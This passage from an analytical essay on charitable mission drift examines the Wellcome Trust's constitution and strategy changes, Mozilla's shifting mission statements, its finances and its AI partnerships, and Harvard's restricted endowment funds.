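The compromise lasted three years. In 1995 Glaxo, a larger British drug company, bid for Wellcome, and the trust got free of the minimum shareholding and sold Glaxo most of its remaining shares. The takeover formed Glaxo Wellcome, now part of GSK. Wellcome's management and a trade union objected, but neither had much legal power over the decision. The charity existed to serve medical research, and its trustees owed their duties to that purpose. By 1995 nobody with power over the shares was obliged to argue for the company's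 survival for its own sake, even if the founder had wanted that.

The sale meets one part of the test for drift, because the trustees clearly would not have sold without a gain in money or security. Security was their whole reason for selling. But drift also requires some harm to the purpose, and the trust spent the proceeds on the research Wellcome had wanted to endow. The sale therefore counts as adaptation, unless preserving the company was itself part of the purpose. That difficulty was smaller for the Hughes trustees, who sold Hughes Aircraft outright in 1985.

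The trust's printed edition of the will, *A copy of the will of the late Sir H S Wellcome* (Wellcome, 1998), came with extracts from amending orders and schemes by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and the Charity Commissioners, who then regulated charities. An earlier copy, owned by the pharmacologist Sir William Paton, listed only High Court orders, the latest from 1971, according to Wellcome Collection's *Will*.

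### The 2001 constitution

On 20 February 2001 the Charity Commissioners made a scheme that replaced "the former trusts of the charity" with a single constitution. Wellcome's *Our governance* calls the result "an updated version of Sir Henry Wellcome's will", which understates the change. The constitution contains no duty to hold shares in any particular company. The trustee may invest as freely as if the money were its own, but must consider whether its investments are diversified enough. It may also sell or give away all of the founder's collections.

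The trustee is a company, the Wellcome Trust Limited, whose directors are called governors. Clause 4 of the Wellcome Trust constitution sets out two objects. The main one is to protect and improve "the health and welfare of humankind" in any of its aspects, and to promote knowledge and education, by supporting research in the biosciences and the development and use of treatments. The other is to promote knowledge and education through the history and study of the biosciences, which covers the museum and library.

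Clause 4 requires the trust to advance the "health and welfare of humankind" by supporting bioscience and treatments, though readers tend to forget the second part. A grant to build a bridge would improve welfare but fall outside the clause. The limit is loose, because clause 6 lets the trustee do anything else that in its own opinion furthers the objects, and clause 15 lets it pursue any one of the objects in whatever way it thinks fit.

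Clause 5 requires the trust, when it pursues research under the main object, to intend to produce results that "add or may add to scientific knowledge". It also states an expectation that a large part of the research may lead to benefits for human life and health. The duty is mild, since nearly every scientist who applies for a grant intends to find something out, but it protects basic research well. If a critic complained that a study of how yeast cells divide would never benefit a patient, the governors could answer that they intended to add to knowledge, as clause 5 requires, and that the expected health benefits need not come from every study.

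Under Clause 17 of the constitution, as amended to 2011, any amendment needs a resolution of at least two-thirds of the governors. Further requirements depend on which provision the governors want to change.

| Part of the constitution | What it covers | What an amendment needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 4 | The objects | The trustee cannot make it |
| Clauses 13, 16 and 17 | Trustee's liabilities, governors' pay, the amendment rule | The trustee cannot make it |
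| Clauses 2 and 18, Schedules C and D | The charity's name, changes to the trustee company's own rules, investment powers, definitions | Two-thirds of governors, then the Commission's written approval |
| Everything else, including clauses 5, 6, 15 and 20 | Research intent, general powers, use of income and capital, questions to the Commission | Two-thirds of governors, then a copy to the Commission |

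The governors also cannot give themselves a power to dissolve the charity. Protecting the amendment rule itself matters because otherwise they could use a two-thirds vote to delete the ban on changing the objects and then change them. Changes to definitions need approval for a similar reason, since a board that could redefine a word in clause 4 could change what the objects mean without amending them.

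Clause 18 deals with a problem similar to the one at Hughes's institute, where the executive committee had tried to take control through the bylaws. The trustee is a company, so whoever controls its articles could change how governors join and leave without changing the charity's constitution. Unless the Commission has approved such a change beforehand, the trustee has to report it and apply for a new scheme.

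More surprisingly, under the power in the bottom row of the table, two-thirds of the governors could apparently delete clause 5 and merely send the Commission a copy. The Commission might object that clause 5 is in substance part of the objects, since it appears under that heading. But under clause 19, headings have no effect on interpretation. The governors could delete the rule on income and capital in the same way, although it is the nearest thing the trust has to a spending requirement. That rule lets the trustee spend capital as freely as income while keeping a proper balance between present and future demands.

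Under clause 20 the trustee may ask the Commission to rule on what the constitution means, or on whether a past or planned action of the trustee is valid. This is much cheaper than a lawsuit against the attorney general, and a ruling carries more weight than a private opinion like Holland's. But only the trustee can apply. A scientist who thinks the governors have misread clause 4 can write to the Commission, but has no right under clause 20 to request a ruling.

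### What the amendments were about

Since 2001 four sets of amendments have followed:

- In January 2009 a scheme added a clause giving creditors who deal with the trustee in good faith a direct claim on the trust's assets. The trust had guaranteed £550 million of bonds in 2006, so it already had lenders to reassure.
- In July 2010 the governors changed the rules on underwriting share offers, with the Commission's approval.
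- In October 2011 a scheme let the governors raise the chairman's pay to as much as twice an ordinary governor's £57,100, and the deputy chairman's to one and a half times.
- On 7 October 2025 the Commission made another scheme.

The first three changes concern borrowing, investment and pay, and each followed the route that clause 17 lays down. The trustee has no power to change the terms on liabilities or pay, so the borrowing and pay changes were made by scheme. The investment change needed only a vote and an approval.

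The public register lists the 2025 scheme by date alone. The scheme did not change the purpose, because the objects in the Charity Commission's *Governing document Wellcome Trust* match those of 2011 word for word. Since the change came by scheme, it probably concerned something the governors could not alter themselves, such as their pay, their liabilities, the amendment rule or the way the trustee company appoints them. Judging by the past, pay seems the most likely, but this is a guess.

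The trust has gone back to its regulator repeatedly over money but, as far as the register shows, has not changed its objects since 2001. To change them, it would have to go to the Commission again, whether it sought a scheme or used the power that English trusts gained in 2024. The objects have been wide enough for everything it has wanted to do, so it has never had to find out how the Commission would respond.

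### New strategies under the same objects

The trust has changed its mission statements more freely, without needing anyone's consent. The newspaper passage on SourceWatch describes the trust as spending money "to improve human and animal health". The governance page now gives the mission as improving "health for everyone by helping great ideas to thrive", and the 2026 accounts announcement describes science solving urgent health challenges "facing everyone". The newer statements mention neither animals nor plants, although clause 4 still covers treatments for both.

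The trust's strategy has changed direction more than once. For most of its history it mainly paid for basic research. In Wellcome's *Discovery research*, research chief Cheryl Moore recalls that the trust later added money for targeted areas and for translational work, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. In October 2020 its director, Jeremy Farrar, announced an overhaul of how it distributed £1.1 billion a year. According to Research Professional News' *Charity ditches translational research in favour of ‘broader range of disciplines’*, the trust would move money away from translational work and toward a "more diverse" range of researchers. Michael Dunn, who led the discovery program, explained in *Our new funding will support bold and creative discovery research* that curiosity-driven science deserves support because advances in health often come from unexpected places.

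Five years later the emphasis had shifted again. John-Arne Røttingen, the current chief executive, argued in his introduction to Wellcome's 2025 annual report that science alone does not change the world. He wanted the trust to move "from inventions to innovations", by which he meant talking to governments and businesses until new treatments reach patients. His favorite example was a trial in Madagascar, which found that an antibiotic pill treats plague as well as an injection, so patients in remote villages may not need a hospital.

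Clause 4 supports both men's positions. It lists research into the biosciences first and the development and application of treatments second, and clause 15 lets the trustee favor either. A translational researcher who lost funding after 2020 may have had good reason to object on the merits, but had no grounds under the charter to challenge the decision.

The trust now organizes its work around discovery research and three health challenges: mental health, infectious disease, and climate and health. The first two challenges fit the objects easily, and the climate program fits less obviously. In Pretoria, researchers had a roof painted with a heat-reducing coating as part of a study of pregnant women and infants. This is research into what heat does to human bodies, so it satisfies clauses 4 and 5. If the trust paid to paint every roof in the city without doing any research, it would be improving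 people's welfare by a means that clause 4 does not name, and it would have to rely on the governors' opinion that the painting furthered the objects.

The trust's advocacy is closer to that line. At the COP30 climate conference in 2025, the trust and a coalition of other philanthropies helped launch a fund, initially $300 million, for work on extreme heat, air pollution and infectious disease. The trust also pays for policy work on reforming the global health system after governments cut their aid. The constitution's schedules allow the trustee to try to influence opinions, legislation and policies, but only to further the trust's objects. In a Wellcome statement on strategy, Røttingen describes the trust's role as using its money, expertise and influence to "guide which science is pursued". Henry Wellcome's trustees also chose which science to fund, so the trust today differs partly in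 being more open about that role and partly in scale.

The trust had external reasons for these changes, since the climate is hotter than it was in 2001 and aid budgets are smaller. The strategy also costs money and brings none in. On the evidence, the changes were an adaptation, though a board with this much latitude could have adapted in several other ways and defended each equally well.

### AI in the trust's research

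Wellcome funds AI through its existing work. AI has no program of its own and is not among the trust's four priorities, which makes the spending harder to add up and harder for an outsider to question. HHMI, by comparison, set up a separate program for AI.

Miranda Wolpert, the trust's director of mental health, has written that AI could help revolutionize treatment, and asks colleagues to approach it with curiosity instead of assumptions. Matt Hurles, who directs the Wellcome Sanger Institute, the genomics research center near Cambridge that the trust supports, is more guarded. Hurles (2026), in *AI acceleration of science*, calls the technology disruptive, rapid and uncertain. He argues that public trust in science depends on scientists discussing the real bottlenecks, some of them physical, alongside the talk of curing all diseases.

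Molly Stevens and Jean-Philippe Vert, the two scientists who joined the governors in autumn 2026, have expertise that includes AI and drug discovery, according to Wellcome. Their appointments may matter more than any single grant, because under clause 6 the trustee judges which additional activities further the objects. A change in the board's membership can therefore change what the objects allow.

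Wellcome's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* requires applicants to declare their use of generative tools, with some exceptions, and forbids reviewers from putting confidential applications into them. All of this fits easily within the trust's constitution. Building a model that predicts how a protein folds is bioscience research in any ordinary sense, and the trust's schedules already mention paying for computer programmers.

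### Whether money forced any of it

Money clearly drove the share sales, since the company wanted capital and the trustees later wanted safety. Its effect on the research strategy is harder to find, because the trust has almost none of the usual financial pressures. It has no customers and does not depend on donors. Wellcome Trust Finance's *Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists the investment portfolio, worth £39.9 billion in September 2025, as the trust's sole source of funds. Julia Gillard, who chairs the governors, says the portfolio lets the trust be "truly independent".

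Wellcome has no payout rule either, yet it spent £1.9 billion on charitable work in 2024–25, about 5.7% of its total funds at the start of the year. HHMI, with a legal minimum of 3.5%, spent 4.1%. A board that wants to spend doesn't need a rule, and Wellcome could afford to spend because its investments had returned 6.4% after inflation. But two charities are too few to show that payout rules are useless, and the Hughes case shows that a rule can make a reluctant board spend.

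Investment returns set the scale of the trust's work. The portfolio grew from roughly £29 billion in 2020 to £38.2 billion after its best return in 25 years, which prompted the trust to promise £16 billion of spending over the following decade, according to Research Professional News' *High investment returns prompt “ambitious” spending plans at UK’s largest charity*. The trust had spent about £10 billion in the previous ten years. The planned average of £1.6 billion a year is about 4.2% of the portfolio, while the earlier £1.1 billion was about 3.8%. Most of the increase therefore came from having more money, and a smaller part came from spending a larger share of it.

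The trust does not appear to have chosen its new subjects because it had half a billion pounds more to spend each year. Farrar had already announced the new direction, with its "urgent health challenges", before the trust made its £16 billion pledge, though the extra money may have made the challenges larger than they would have been. HHMI, by contrast, moved into science education after it became obliged to spend more.

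Investing has still become a big business within the charity. The best-paid member of the investment team earned more than £4.47 million in 2024–25, while the chief executive earned £949,000, according to Civil Society's *Wellcome’s investments near £40bn as charitable spending rises* (2026). That gap reflects what fund managers earn elsewhere, and the portfolio has returned 13.2% a year since 1985. The gap also fits the record of amendments, in which the trust has repeatedly needed new legal powers for its finances but none for its research.

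A long fall in the markets would be a better test. Gillard has acknowledged that high valuations may reduce future returns. The trust spent £5.2 billion in the first three years of its plan, which leaves £10.8 billion for the remaining seven, or about £1.5 billion a year. The governors could therefore cut annual spending by about a fifth from its 2025 level and still keep their public promise. Under clause 15, they would decide which programs lost funding.

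## New mission documents under an old charter: Mozilla

The Mozilla Foundation is a California charity that owns the company behind the Firefox web browser. It began in July 2003 with start-up support from America Online's Netscape division, which had launched the Mozilla open-source software project in 1998. Unlike HHMI and the Wellcome Trust, which are funded by their endowments, Mozilla earns most of its money from Google and other search companies, which pay to have their search engines offered to Firefox users. Its leaders have rewritten the public description of its purpose many times since 2003, apparently without changing the purpose clause in its charter.

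### A purpose clause about software

Mitchell Baker, who co-founded Mozilla and chaired the Foundation's board, explained the Foundation's legal status in a blog post, *the many meanings of non profit* (2007). According to the articles of incorporation quoted there, the Foundation's "specific purpose" is "to promote the development of, public access to and adoption of" Mozilla's open-source software for browsing the web and using the internet.

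The purpose in Mozilla's charter is much narrower than HHMI's "promotion of human knowledge" because it names a product. An outsider can check whether the software exists, whether the public can get it and roughly how many people use it.

In another post, Baker described the Foundation as "dedicated to promoting the Internet as a universal, innovative platform accessible to all". She probably saw no conflict between the two descriptions, since a free browser was Mozilla's way of keeping the internet open. But under the second, the browser is a means to a larger end, which a board can pursue through grants, lobbying or AI research instead.

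The 2003 wording probably still stands. The Mozilla Foundation's online list of governance documents includes an amendment to the company's articles but none to the foundation's own. Katz's account of American charities suggests that the directors could amend the clause if they wanted to. In California, an amendment might not free the foundation's existing assets for new purposes, because the court in the Queen of Angels case held a hospital charity to the work it had always done.

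Baker's posts also explain why nobody tells the Foundation how much to spend. American law sets a payout rule for private foundations, which usually live on one family's money, but Mozilla counts as a public charity. (California calls it a "nonprofit public benefit corporation", which has nothing to do with the for-profit public benefit corporation.)

### How the charity controls the company

In 2005 the Foundation set up a taxable company, soon renamed Mozilla Corporation, to develop and distribute Firefox. The company's charter states almost no specific purpose. The Mozilla Foundation's *Articles of Incorporation of M. F. Technologies* (2005), which use the company's original name, allow "any lawful act or activity" open to a California business apart from banking, trust work and the licensed professions. Most business corporations have similar wording, which lets them change their line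 of business without amending their articles.

The Mozilla Foundation put the mission in the company's bylaws instead. Under the *Bylaws of M.F. Technologies*, the company's primary purpose is to advance the Foundation's objectives of "promoting choice and innovation on the Internet". The company's directors can amend most of the bylaws, including that sentence, leaving the Foundation to reverse the change. The sentence also describes the Foundation's objectives more broadly than the Foundation's own articles did two years earlier.

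The Foundation controls the company by owning all its shares. It elects the directors every year, can dismiss the whole board without giving a reason, and can rewrite the bylaws by its own vote. The original bylaws set the board at three directors but let them raise the number to seven and fill the vacancies themselves, so three directors could probably have added four allies before the Foundation reacted. *Amendment No. 1 to Bylaws of Mozilla Corporation* (Mozilla Foundation, 2006), adopted in October, still let either the board or the shareholder set the number. Three weeks later the directors voted unanimously to give up that power, and only the shareholder can now change the size of the board (Mozilla Foundation, *Certificate of Second Amendment to the Bylaws of Mozilla Corporation*, 2006).

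Tax law gives the Foundation a reason to choose the company's directors and then mostly leave them alone. According to a 1986 IRS training paper that Baker quoted, if a charity manages its subsidiary day to day, or leaves the subsidiary's board no independence, the IRS may treat the business as the charity's own and question the charity's tax exemption.

The two organizations have also shared leaders. The Mozilla Foundation's *About the Foundation* shows that Baker chaired the Foundation's board in 2017, and she later became the company's chief executive. Someone who has worked on both sides will understand the business better than an outsider, but may find it harder to vote out the company's board.

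Little of the company's money reaches the charity. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2014, the company pays the Foundation a license fee of 2% of its net revenue from the Mozilla trademarks, after some deductions. The fee brought the Foundation $6.1 million that year, when the group earned $323.3 million in royalties. In 2023 the Foundation received $18.6 million from the company and its sister organizations, according to Mozilla, plus $7.8 million in donations and grants.

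Most of Mozilla's reserves also seem to belong to subsidiaries. ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation* lists the Foundation's own assets as $123 million in 2024, while Mozilla reports about $1.4 billion in reserves for the whole group. The 2003 purpose clause governs the subsidiaries' money only through the Foundation's votes as owner.

### What each new text changed

Mozilla has described its purpose in web pages, tax filings, a manifesto and strategy papers, without needing outside approval for any of them. The table compares the main versions.

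| Year and text | The purpose as worded | What it added | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, articles | Develop and spread Mozilla's open-source software | | |
| 2006, website | Support the software project and its mission to "preserve choice and promote innovation" | A goal for the internet as a whole | The public's adoption of Mozilla software as an aim |
| 2007, Manifesto | Ten principles, including privacy, open source and a balance between profit and public benefit | Privacy, and a place for commerce | Any Mozilla product, from the principles themselves |
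| 2016, tax filing | Keep the internet "a universal open platform" and promote "continued innovation" | The internet as a public resource | The word "choice" |
| 2018, addendum to the Manifesto | An internet that includes everyone and encourages civil discourse and verifiable facts | How people treat each other online | Nothing |
| 2021, tax filing | The 2016 wording, with "more trustworthy innovation" | Trustworthiness | "Continued" |
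| 2025, strategy | "Guard the open nature of the internet" by doing for AI what Mozilla did for the web | AI, and income as a second measure of success | The volunteers named in the tax filings |

In 2006, the Mozilla website still tied the Foundation's mission to the software, saying it existed to give the open-source project organizational, legal and financial support. The Manifesto weakened that link by setting out, in Mozilla's words, a vision of the internet that participants "want Mozilla Foundation to pursue". It gave contributors no vote on whether the Foundation pursued that vision.

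The smallest edit to the Mozilla Foundation's mission line may be the most revealing, because it followed a change in the Foundation's programs. In its 2016 tax filing, the Foundation said it promoted "continued innovation". In its *Form 990* for 2021, the phrase became "more trustworthy innovation". An archive of Mozilla's strategies shows where the adjective came from. The Foundation ran a movement for "internet health" from 2016, turned to "trustworthy AI" in 2019 and published a white paper on it in December 2020. One would expect programs to change before the mission line when a board can move money without asking anyone.

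Mozilla tends to present each new version of its mission as the original one. In its 2018 annual report, Mozilla wrote that its mission "has always been" to protect and shape the internet as a global public resource. Its strategy for 2026 to 2028, dated June 2025, traces the duty to "guard the open nature of the internet" to a commitment made to the public and the IRS when the Foundation was created (Mozilla, 2025).

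The specific purpose that Baker quoted does not include that phrase. It may come from the Foundation's application for tax exemption, a separate document, in which case Mozilla did make the promise in its early days. The choice of document still matters, because "open nature of the internet" covers AI models, startup investments and government lobbying, while a duty to promote Mozilla's own browser covers much less.

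The strategy also refers to a mission page from 2000, before the Foundation existed. On it, Mozilla said it should work as a "switchboard" connecting thousands of contributors and that it was not the main author of the code. This supports today's leaders, who want Mozilla to fund and coordinate a wider movement. But the charity's founders knew of that idea and still wrote a clause about software.

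### Twenty years of search payments

Mozilla's income grew quickly from a small base. Safekipedia's *Mozilla Corporation*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives revenue of $52.9 million for 2005, 95% of it from Google, and puts Google's share of the company's income at about 86% in 2024. The audited accounts do not name the payers. They do record royalties, most of which come from search, as the Mozilla Foundation's figures show:

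| Year | Royalties ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 306.1 | 255.4 |
| 2014 | 323.3 | 266.5 |
| 2021 | 527.6 | 1,054.2 |
| 2022 | 510.4 | 1,197.8 |
| 2023 | 494.9 | 1,336.0 |

In 2014, royalties made up 98% of the group's unrestricted revenue, and about 90% of the royalties came from its main search contracts. One of these, with Google, expired that November. A new contract with Yahoo, which became Firefox's default search engine in the United States, began in December and was due to run until the end of 2019. Mozilla left the Yahoo deal early, in 2017, and went back to Google. The switch showed that Mozilla could get search companies to compete for the default position, at least while two large ones wanted it.

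Mozilla's attempts to earn money outside search have been uneven. Income from subscriptions and advertising fell about 14%, from $75.7 million in 2022 to $64.8 million in 2023. gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) pointed out that this income was meant to make up for shrinking search payments. Royalties fell more slowly, so their share of the two combined rose from 87% to 88%. Spending rose by $71 million that year, to $496 million.

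Mozilla has cut staff while its reserves grew. It laid off about 250 people in August 2020 and closed its Taiwan branch. TechCrunch reported that the Foundation laid off 30% of its own staff in late 2024 and dropped its advocacy division. Critics such as BohwaZ have discussed that story alongside the pay of Mozilla's executives. Mozilla's net assets rose from $843 million at the end of 2020 to more than $1.3 billion three years later, five times the 2014 figure.

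Mozilla's 2025 strategy puts Firefox's audience at 145 million monthly users, while its annual report for the same year puts it at about 200 million. One figure may leave out phones, but Mozilla does not explain the difference. Several of its search contracts pay according to what users do, so a smaller audience reduces Mozilla's income as well as its influence over the web. Improving Firefox therefore serves the mission and the business equally, and an observer can learn little about Mozilla's motives from a decision to do so.

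### The double bottom line

In the 2025 strategy, Mozilla measures itself by a "double bottom line" of mission and money. The headline target for money is to increase income from outside search and Google by 20% a year, from about $90 million in 2025. Three years of that growth would bring it to about $156 million:

$90 million × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ $156 million

The strategy gives search's share of revenue as about 85% in one place and 80% in another. At the higher figure, the $90 million of non-search revenue is the other 15%, and search brings in about $510 million. If search revenue stayed level, the $156 million target for 2028 would be about 23% of the total. Mozilla could therefore meet its target and still depend on one kind of customer for more than three-quarters of its revenue. The non-search share would rise faster if search payments collapsed, so a rising share alone would not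 show success.

Mozilla's main mission target is for every operating organization in the group to have at least one flagship AI product that advances the Manifesto, and to track that product's effects. In 2025, 40% of them met it. Two other measures cover written explanations of how each product serves the Manifesto, starting from 0%, and growth in the community of contributors, for which Mozilla had no baseline.

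None of these measures counts people using an open-source browser, the outcome the 2003 clause names. Mozilla would score better on these measures than it does now if it had fewer Firefox users and five AI products. The measures also reward launching AI products more clearly than keeping the internet open, because a launch is easy to see and Mozilla itself decides whether the product advances the Manifesto.

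The public version is softer. Under the mission line in Mozilla's annual report, all its products should offer trustworthy AI or "no AI at all". Mozilla could meet the strategy's target while ignoring users who want no AI, but it could not meet the published line that way. In the same report, Mozilla plans to spend about $650 million in 2026. Roughly 80% of that is still for core products such as Firefox and the Thunderbird email program, even though the mission targets don't include Firefox. The remaining $130 million or so is for open-source AI, new ventures and grants.

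One sentence in Mozilla's strategy acts as a weak payout rule. Mozilla writes that its charitable programs are "core to our tax-exempt status" and must stay in proportion to its growing investment returns. The Foundation has spent $125 million on philanthropic programs since 2020. The 3.5% rule at HHMI gave the IRS a number to check, but Mozilla and the IRS could disagree about what "in proportion" requires.

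### Privacy, advertising and AI in Firefox

In February 2025 Mozilla introduced the first terms of use for Firefox. The original version included a broad license to whatever users typed or uploaded through the browser. Mozilla also withdrew a long-standing promise never to sell users' data. After an outcry it rewrote the license within days, but it did not restore the promise. Mozilla explained that some laws define a "sale" of data very broadly, and that it shares some data with partners to keep Firefox commercially viable.

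The Manifesto's fourth principle calls privacy "fundamental" and warns against treating it as optional. That text did not change, but in the strategy written a few months after the outcry, Mozilla proposes to "optimize for privacy" where it matters most to users, and says AI turns user data from something to protect into something essential for making valuable products. Mainstream users who accept data sharing in return for a better product may be content with the new approach, but those who chose Firefox for the old promise have lost something, and Mozilla's stated reason for the change was partly commercial. Of the recent changes, this is the closest to mission drift. Mozilla's best defense is that its practices may not have changed, in which case it only stopped describing them too generously.

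In 2024, Mozilla bought Anonym, a company that measures the effect of advertisements while limiting what advertisers learn about individuals. In its strategy, Mozilla calls its advertising "promising, but early". Advertising fits the Manifesto's principle that commercial profit and public benefit should balance, and Mozilla argues that it can push the industry toward better practices. But the business also gives Mozilla a reason to collect more data. Outsiders can't yet tell which effect is larger, though judging by the 2023 accounts, the business was probably too small to reform an industry.

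When it announced its annual report in January 2026, Mozilla acknowledged that some of its users hate AI and "don't want any of it". In the report's roadmap, Mozilla promises a future in which people choose "when, how and even if" they use these technologies. In early 2026 it added a setting to Firefox that turns off the browser's AI features. This counts in Mozilla's favor on the test of whether a new reading ever requires the organization to give anything up, because every user who turns AI off is one fewer customer for the partners Mozilla hopes to earn money from.

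On September 16, 2026, Mozilla announced a partnership with the French AI developer Mistral. Rakt (2026), in *L'IA française de Mistral est désormais intégrée à Mozilla Firefox*, reported that Firefox's AI assistant would offer the Mistral Small 4 model in the United States and Canada, and that the deal let Mozilla launch the assistant in France. *La startup française Mistral AI et Mozilla annoncent un nouveau partenariat* reported that Britain and Germany would follow later in the year, and described a promise not to store conversations on servers.

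Mozilla (2026) justified the partnership in terms of whether people have "meaningful choice about AI at all". This extends the 2006 mission of preserving choice from browsers to AI models. Mistral advertised the result as open, private and multilingual. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a browser that offered only one American company's model would narrow its users' options. But it would be just as sound if Mistral paid for the placement, as search engines do, so we cannot tell from it whether Mozilla entered the partnership for its mission or for money.

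Other deals follow the same pattern. In August 2026 Firefox added the private search engine Startpage in five European countries and Exa to supply AI answers (Rijo, 2026, *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries*). Firefox users were already making more than a billion Startpage searches a year through add-ons, so many of them had sought it out. In October Mozilla released a version of Firefox for institutions. Mozilla's *Découvrez Firefox Enterprise* (2026) presents it as an independent alternative at a time when institutions are rethinking who controls their technology.

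### Does survival now drive the mission?

Critics complain that Mozilla depends too heavily on Google, which gHacks called unwise for any business. They also complain that its efforts to escape this dependence, through advertising and AI, take it away from its purpose. thelibre.news' *behind mozillas finances* noted that the Foundation rarely mentions Firefox or Thunderbird in its own program, leaving them to for-profit subsidiaries while it concentrates on AI. To satisfy both complaints, Mozilla would have to fund its browser with hundreds of millions of dollars a year from sources other than search, advertising or AI.

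The antitrust case against Google in the United States made Mozilla's dependence on Google's payments public. A federal judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly through payments like those Mozilla receives, but later refused to ban the payments. Belfiore (2026) reported in *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil* that the Justice Department has asked an appeals court to impose the ban. Mozilla has warned that losing the money could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). Mozilla, which says it "was born to challenge a tech monopoly", is now arguing that Google should be allowed to keep paying it.

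The warning is self-interested, but the arithmetic supports it. If search income disappeared and Mozilla kept its 2026 budget, it would be short by about $560 million a year, and its $1.4 billion in reserves would last two and a half years. If it instead treated the reserves as an endowment and spent about 4% a year, as HHMI does, it would have $56 million a year, about a quarter of what it spent on software development in 2014. That might sustain a much smaller project with volunteers, but probably not a browser that competes with Google's. If Firefox closed, more of the web would run on browser engines that Google and Apple control, so Mozilla's interest overlaps with the public's here.

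Mozilla answers the second complaint by arguing that the contest over openness has moved to AI. Mark Surman, its president, argues in a Mozilla statement that the public can either let "Big AI" decide how the internet works or build something open and decentralized. Mozilla's strategy also includes a forecast that search will decline as people put their questions to generative AI. If that is right, an organization that only made a browser would lose both its income and its relevance. AI has changed how people find information since 2003, so Mozilla can point to a real outside change that came before its new reading of its charter.

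The reply is weaker where Mozilla rewrites its own history. In its annual report, Mozilla credits its success against a monopoly to the open ecosystem it helped create, and denies that its aim was to become "a significant player in the browser market". On this account, Firefox's shrinking is no great failure, and funding other people's AI startups continues the original work. But under the 2003 clause, public adoption of Mozilla's software was itself the goal. Mozilla's account deserves some suspicion because it excuses the decline of its main product, though Firefox's early success did push rival browsers to improve, which benefited people who never installed it.

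The most telling change may be Mozilla's plan to shift resources to building AI that serves the public. In the strategy, Mozilla complains that much of the Foundation's work has focused on "the downsides and risks of technology" and that outsiders see the Foundation as an advocacy group. By then the Foundation had already dropped its advocacy division. Research into harms can embarrass Mozilla's corporate customers and partners, a risk that building tools avoids. Yet public-interest AI tools earn no money either, and Mozilla plausibly argues that criticism alone leaves people with nothing else to use. Calling this drift would require evidence that partners or income influenced the choice, and none has come to light.

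On the whole, the move into AI looks more like adaptation, because Firefox still gets most of the budget, Mozilla has made its reasons public, and users can refuse the new features. Mozilla's withdrawal of its data promise is harder to excuse.

### What an outsider can check

Mozilla discloses a good deal. The Mozilla Foundation's *Annual Reports and Financials* gathers its articles, bylaws, tax filings and audited accounts, and Mozilla has published a strategy that lists "slow" among its own weaknesses, which few organizations do. But the accounts arrive late. The auditors signed the 2014 accounts in September 2015, and the 2023 figures came out in December 2024.

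| Commitment | What an outsider can examine | What remains with Mozilla |
|---|---|---|
| Promote Mozilla's open-source software | The published code, and whether people can still download a current Firefox | How long it means to fund its own browser engine |
| Grow non-search income by 20% a year | Royalties, subscriptions and advertising in the audited accounts | How royalties divide between search and other partners |
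| Let users choose "no AI at all" | Firefox's settings, in every new version | Whether the choice will last |
| Limit what servers store of AI conversations | The privacy terms | What the servers actually hold |
| Have every organization's AI advance the Manifesto | Whether a product exists | Whether the product advances anything |

The commitments about money and software are easier to check than those about values. The withdrawn promise not to sell data was unusually useful because it was short and absolute, so a single sale would have broken it.

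The public can check Mozilla's conduct against its mission but has little power to enforce it. Mozilla's *Building a balanced portfolio* says that "our shareholders are the people of the internet". Legally, Mozilla Corporation's only shareholder is the Foundation, whose directors answer to no outside owners. Users have no vote, though they can switch browsers, and Mozilla rewrote its license in 2025 after enough of them complained. The IRS can question the Foundation's tax exemption if the charitable programs become too small relative to the group's wealth, and California's attorney general can act on the purpose clause.

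The 2003 clause would be most useful to an attorney general if Mozilla left the browser market, as it has warned it might, and kept its reserves. The Foundation's companies would then be spending over a billion dollars, earned mainly from Firefox, on something else. A duty to guard the open internet would give the state almost no grounds to object, because AI grants and startup investments plainly serve that purpose. Under the 2003 clause, the state could ask which Mozilla software the money was promoting. The Foundation could answer that "Internet application software" includes AI tools, as long as they were open source and Mozilla's own.

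## Spending rules and restricted gifts: university endowments

A university's endowment is invested money whose returns help pay for its work. Much of it usually comes from donors who specified what their gifts were for. Trustees must therefore follow gift agreements as well as the charter, and an agreement may restrict a gift to one purpose even though the charter allows almost anything educational.

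### Harvard's charter and its 15,000 funds

The Massachusetts legislature gave Harvard its charter in 1650. The charter made the President and Fellows a corporation with "perpetual succession" and let them elect their own successors, according to George Mason University's transcription. The opening passage, reproduced on the website Our Christian Heritage, gives the purpose by describing donations "for the advancement of all good literature arts and sciences" and for anything that might help educate the "English and Indian youth of this country in knowledge and godliness".

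Harvard's 1650 charter names two purposes, "the advancement of all good literature, arts, and sciences" and "the education of the English and Indian youth of this country." Harvard's current teaching easily fits the first, but the second has had less influence. The college put up a building for Native students in the 1650s, but few studied there, and it was pulled down before 1700. Because the charter set no number of places or budget for Native students, it would have been hard to say when Harvard stopped complying.

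Donors were more specific than the charter. According to SNAC, an online guide to archives, early bequests to Harvard often named a use, and some were for Indian education and missionary work. These bequests provided money for purposes the charter had named but not funded. Individuals gave $178,919 between 1636 and 1805, and $13.8 million between 1806 and 1900.

Harvard's endowment consists of roughly 15,000 separate funds, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). Restricted gifts make up 80% of them, and most of the rest belong to particular schools. Less than 5% of the $68 billion endowment, or less than $3.4 billion, can be used anywhere in the university. Harvard University's *Harvard's Endowment* calls it a "common misconception" that a university can draw on an endowment like a bank account.

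A gift restriction is much easier to enforce in court than the charter. A judge can compare a gift's terms with the university's ledger, but to prove a breach of the 1650 clause someone would have to show that Harvard was neglecting learning in general. Few people can bring either kind of case, since donors mostly lack standing to sue. Donors can secure standing by keeping a property right in the gift, but they may then lose their tax deduction, as a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell explains. New York law also gives standing to a small, clearly defined group with a special interest in the gift, which might include the holders of a named scholarship but would not include the youth of a whole country.

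### What the endowment statute asks of a board

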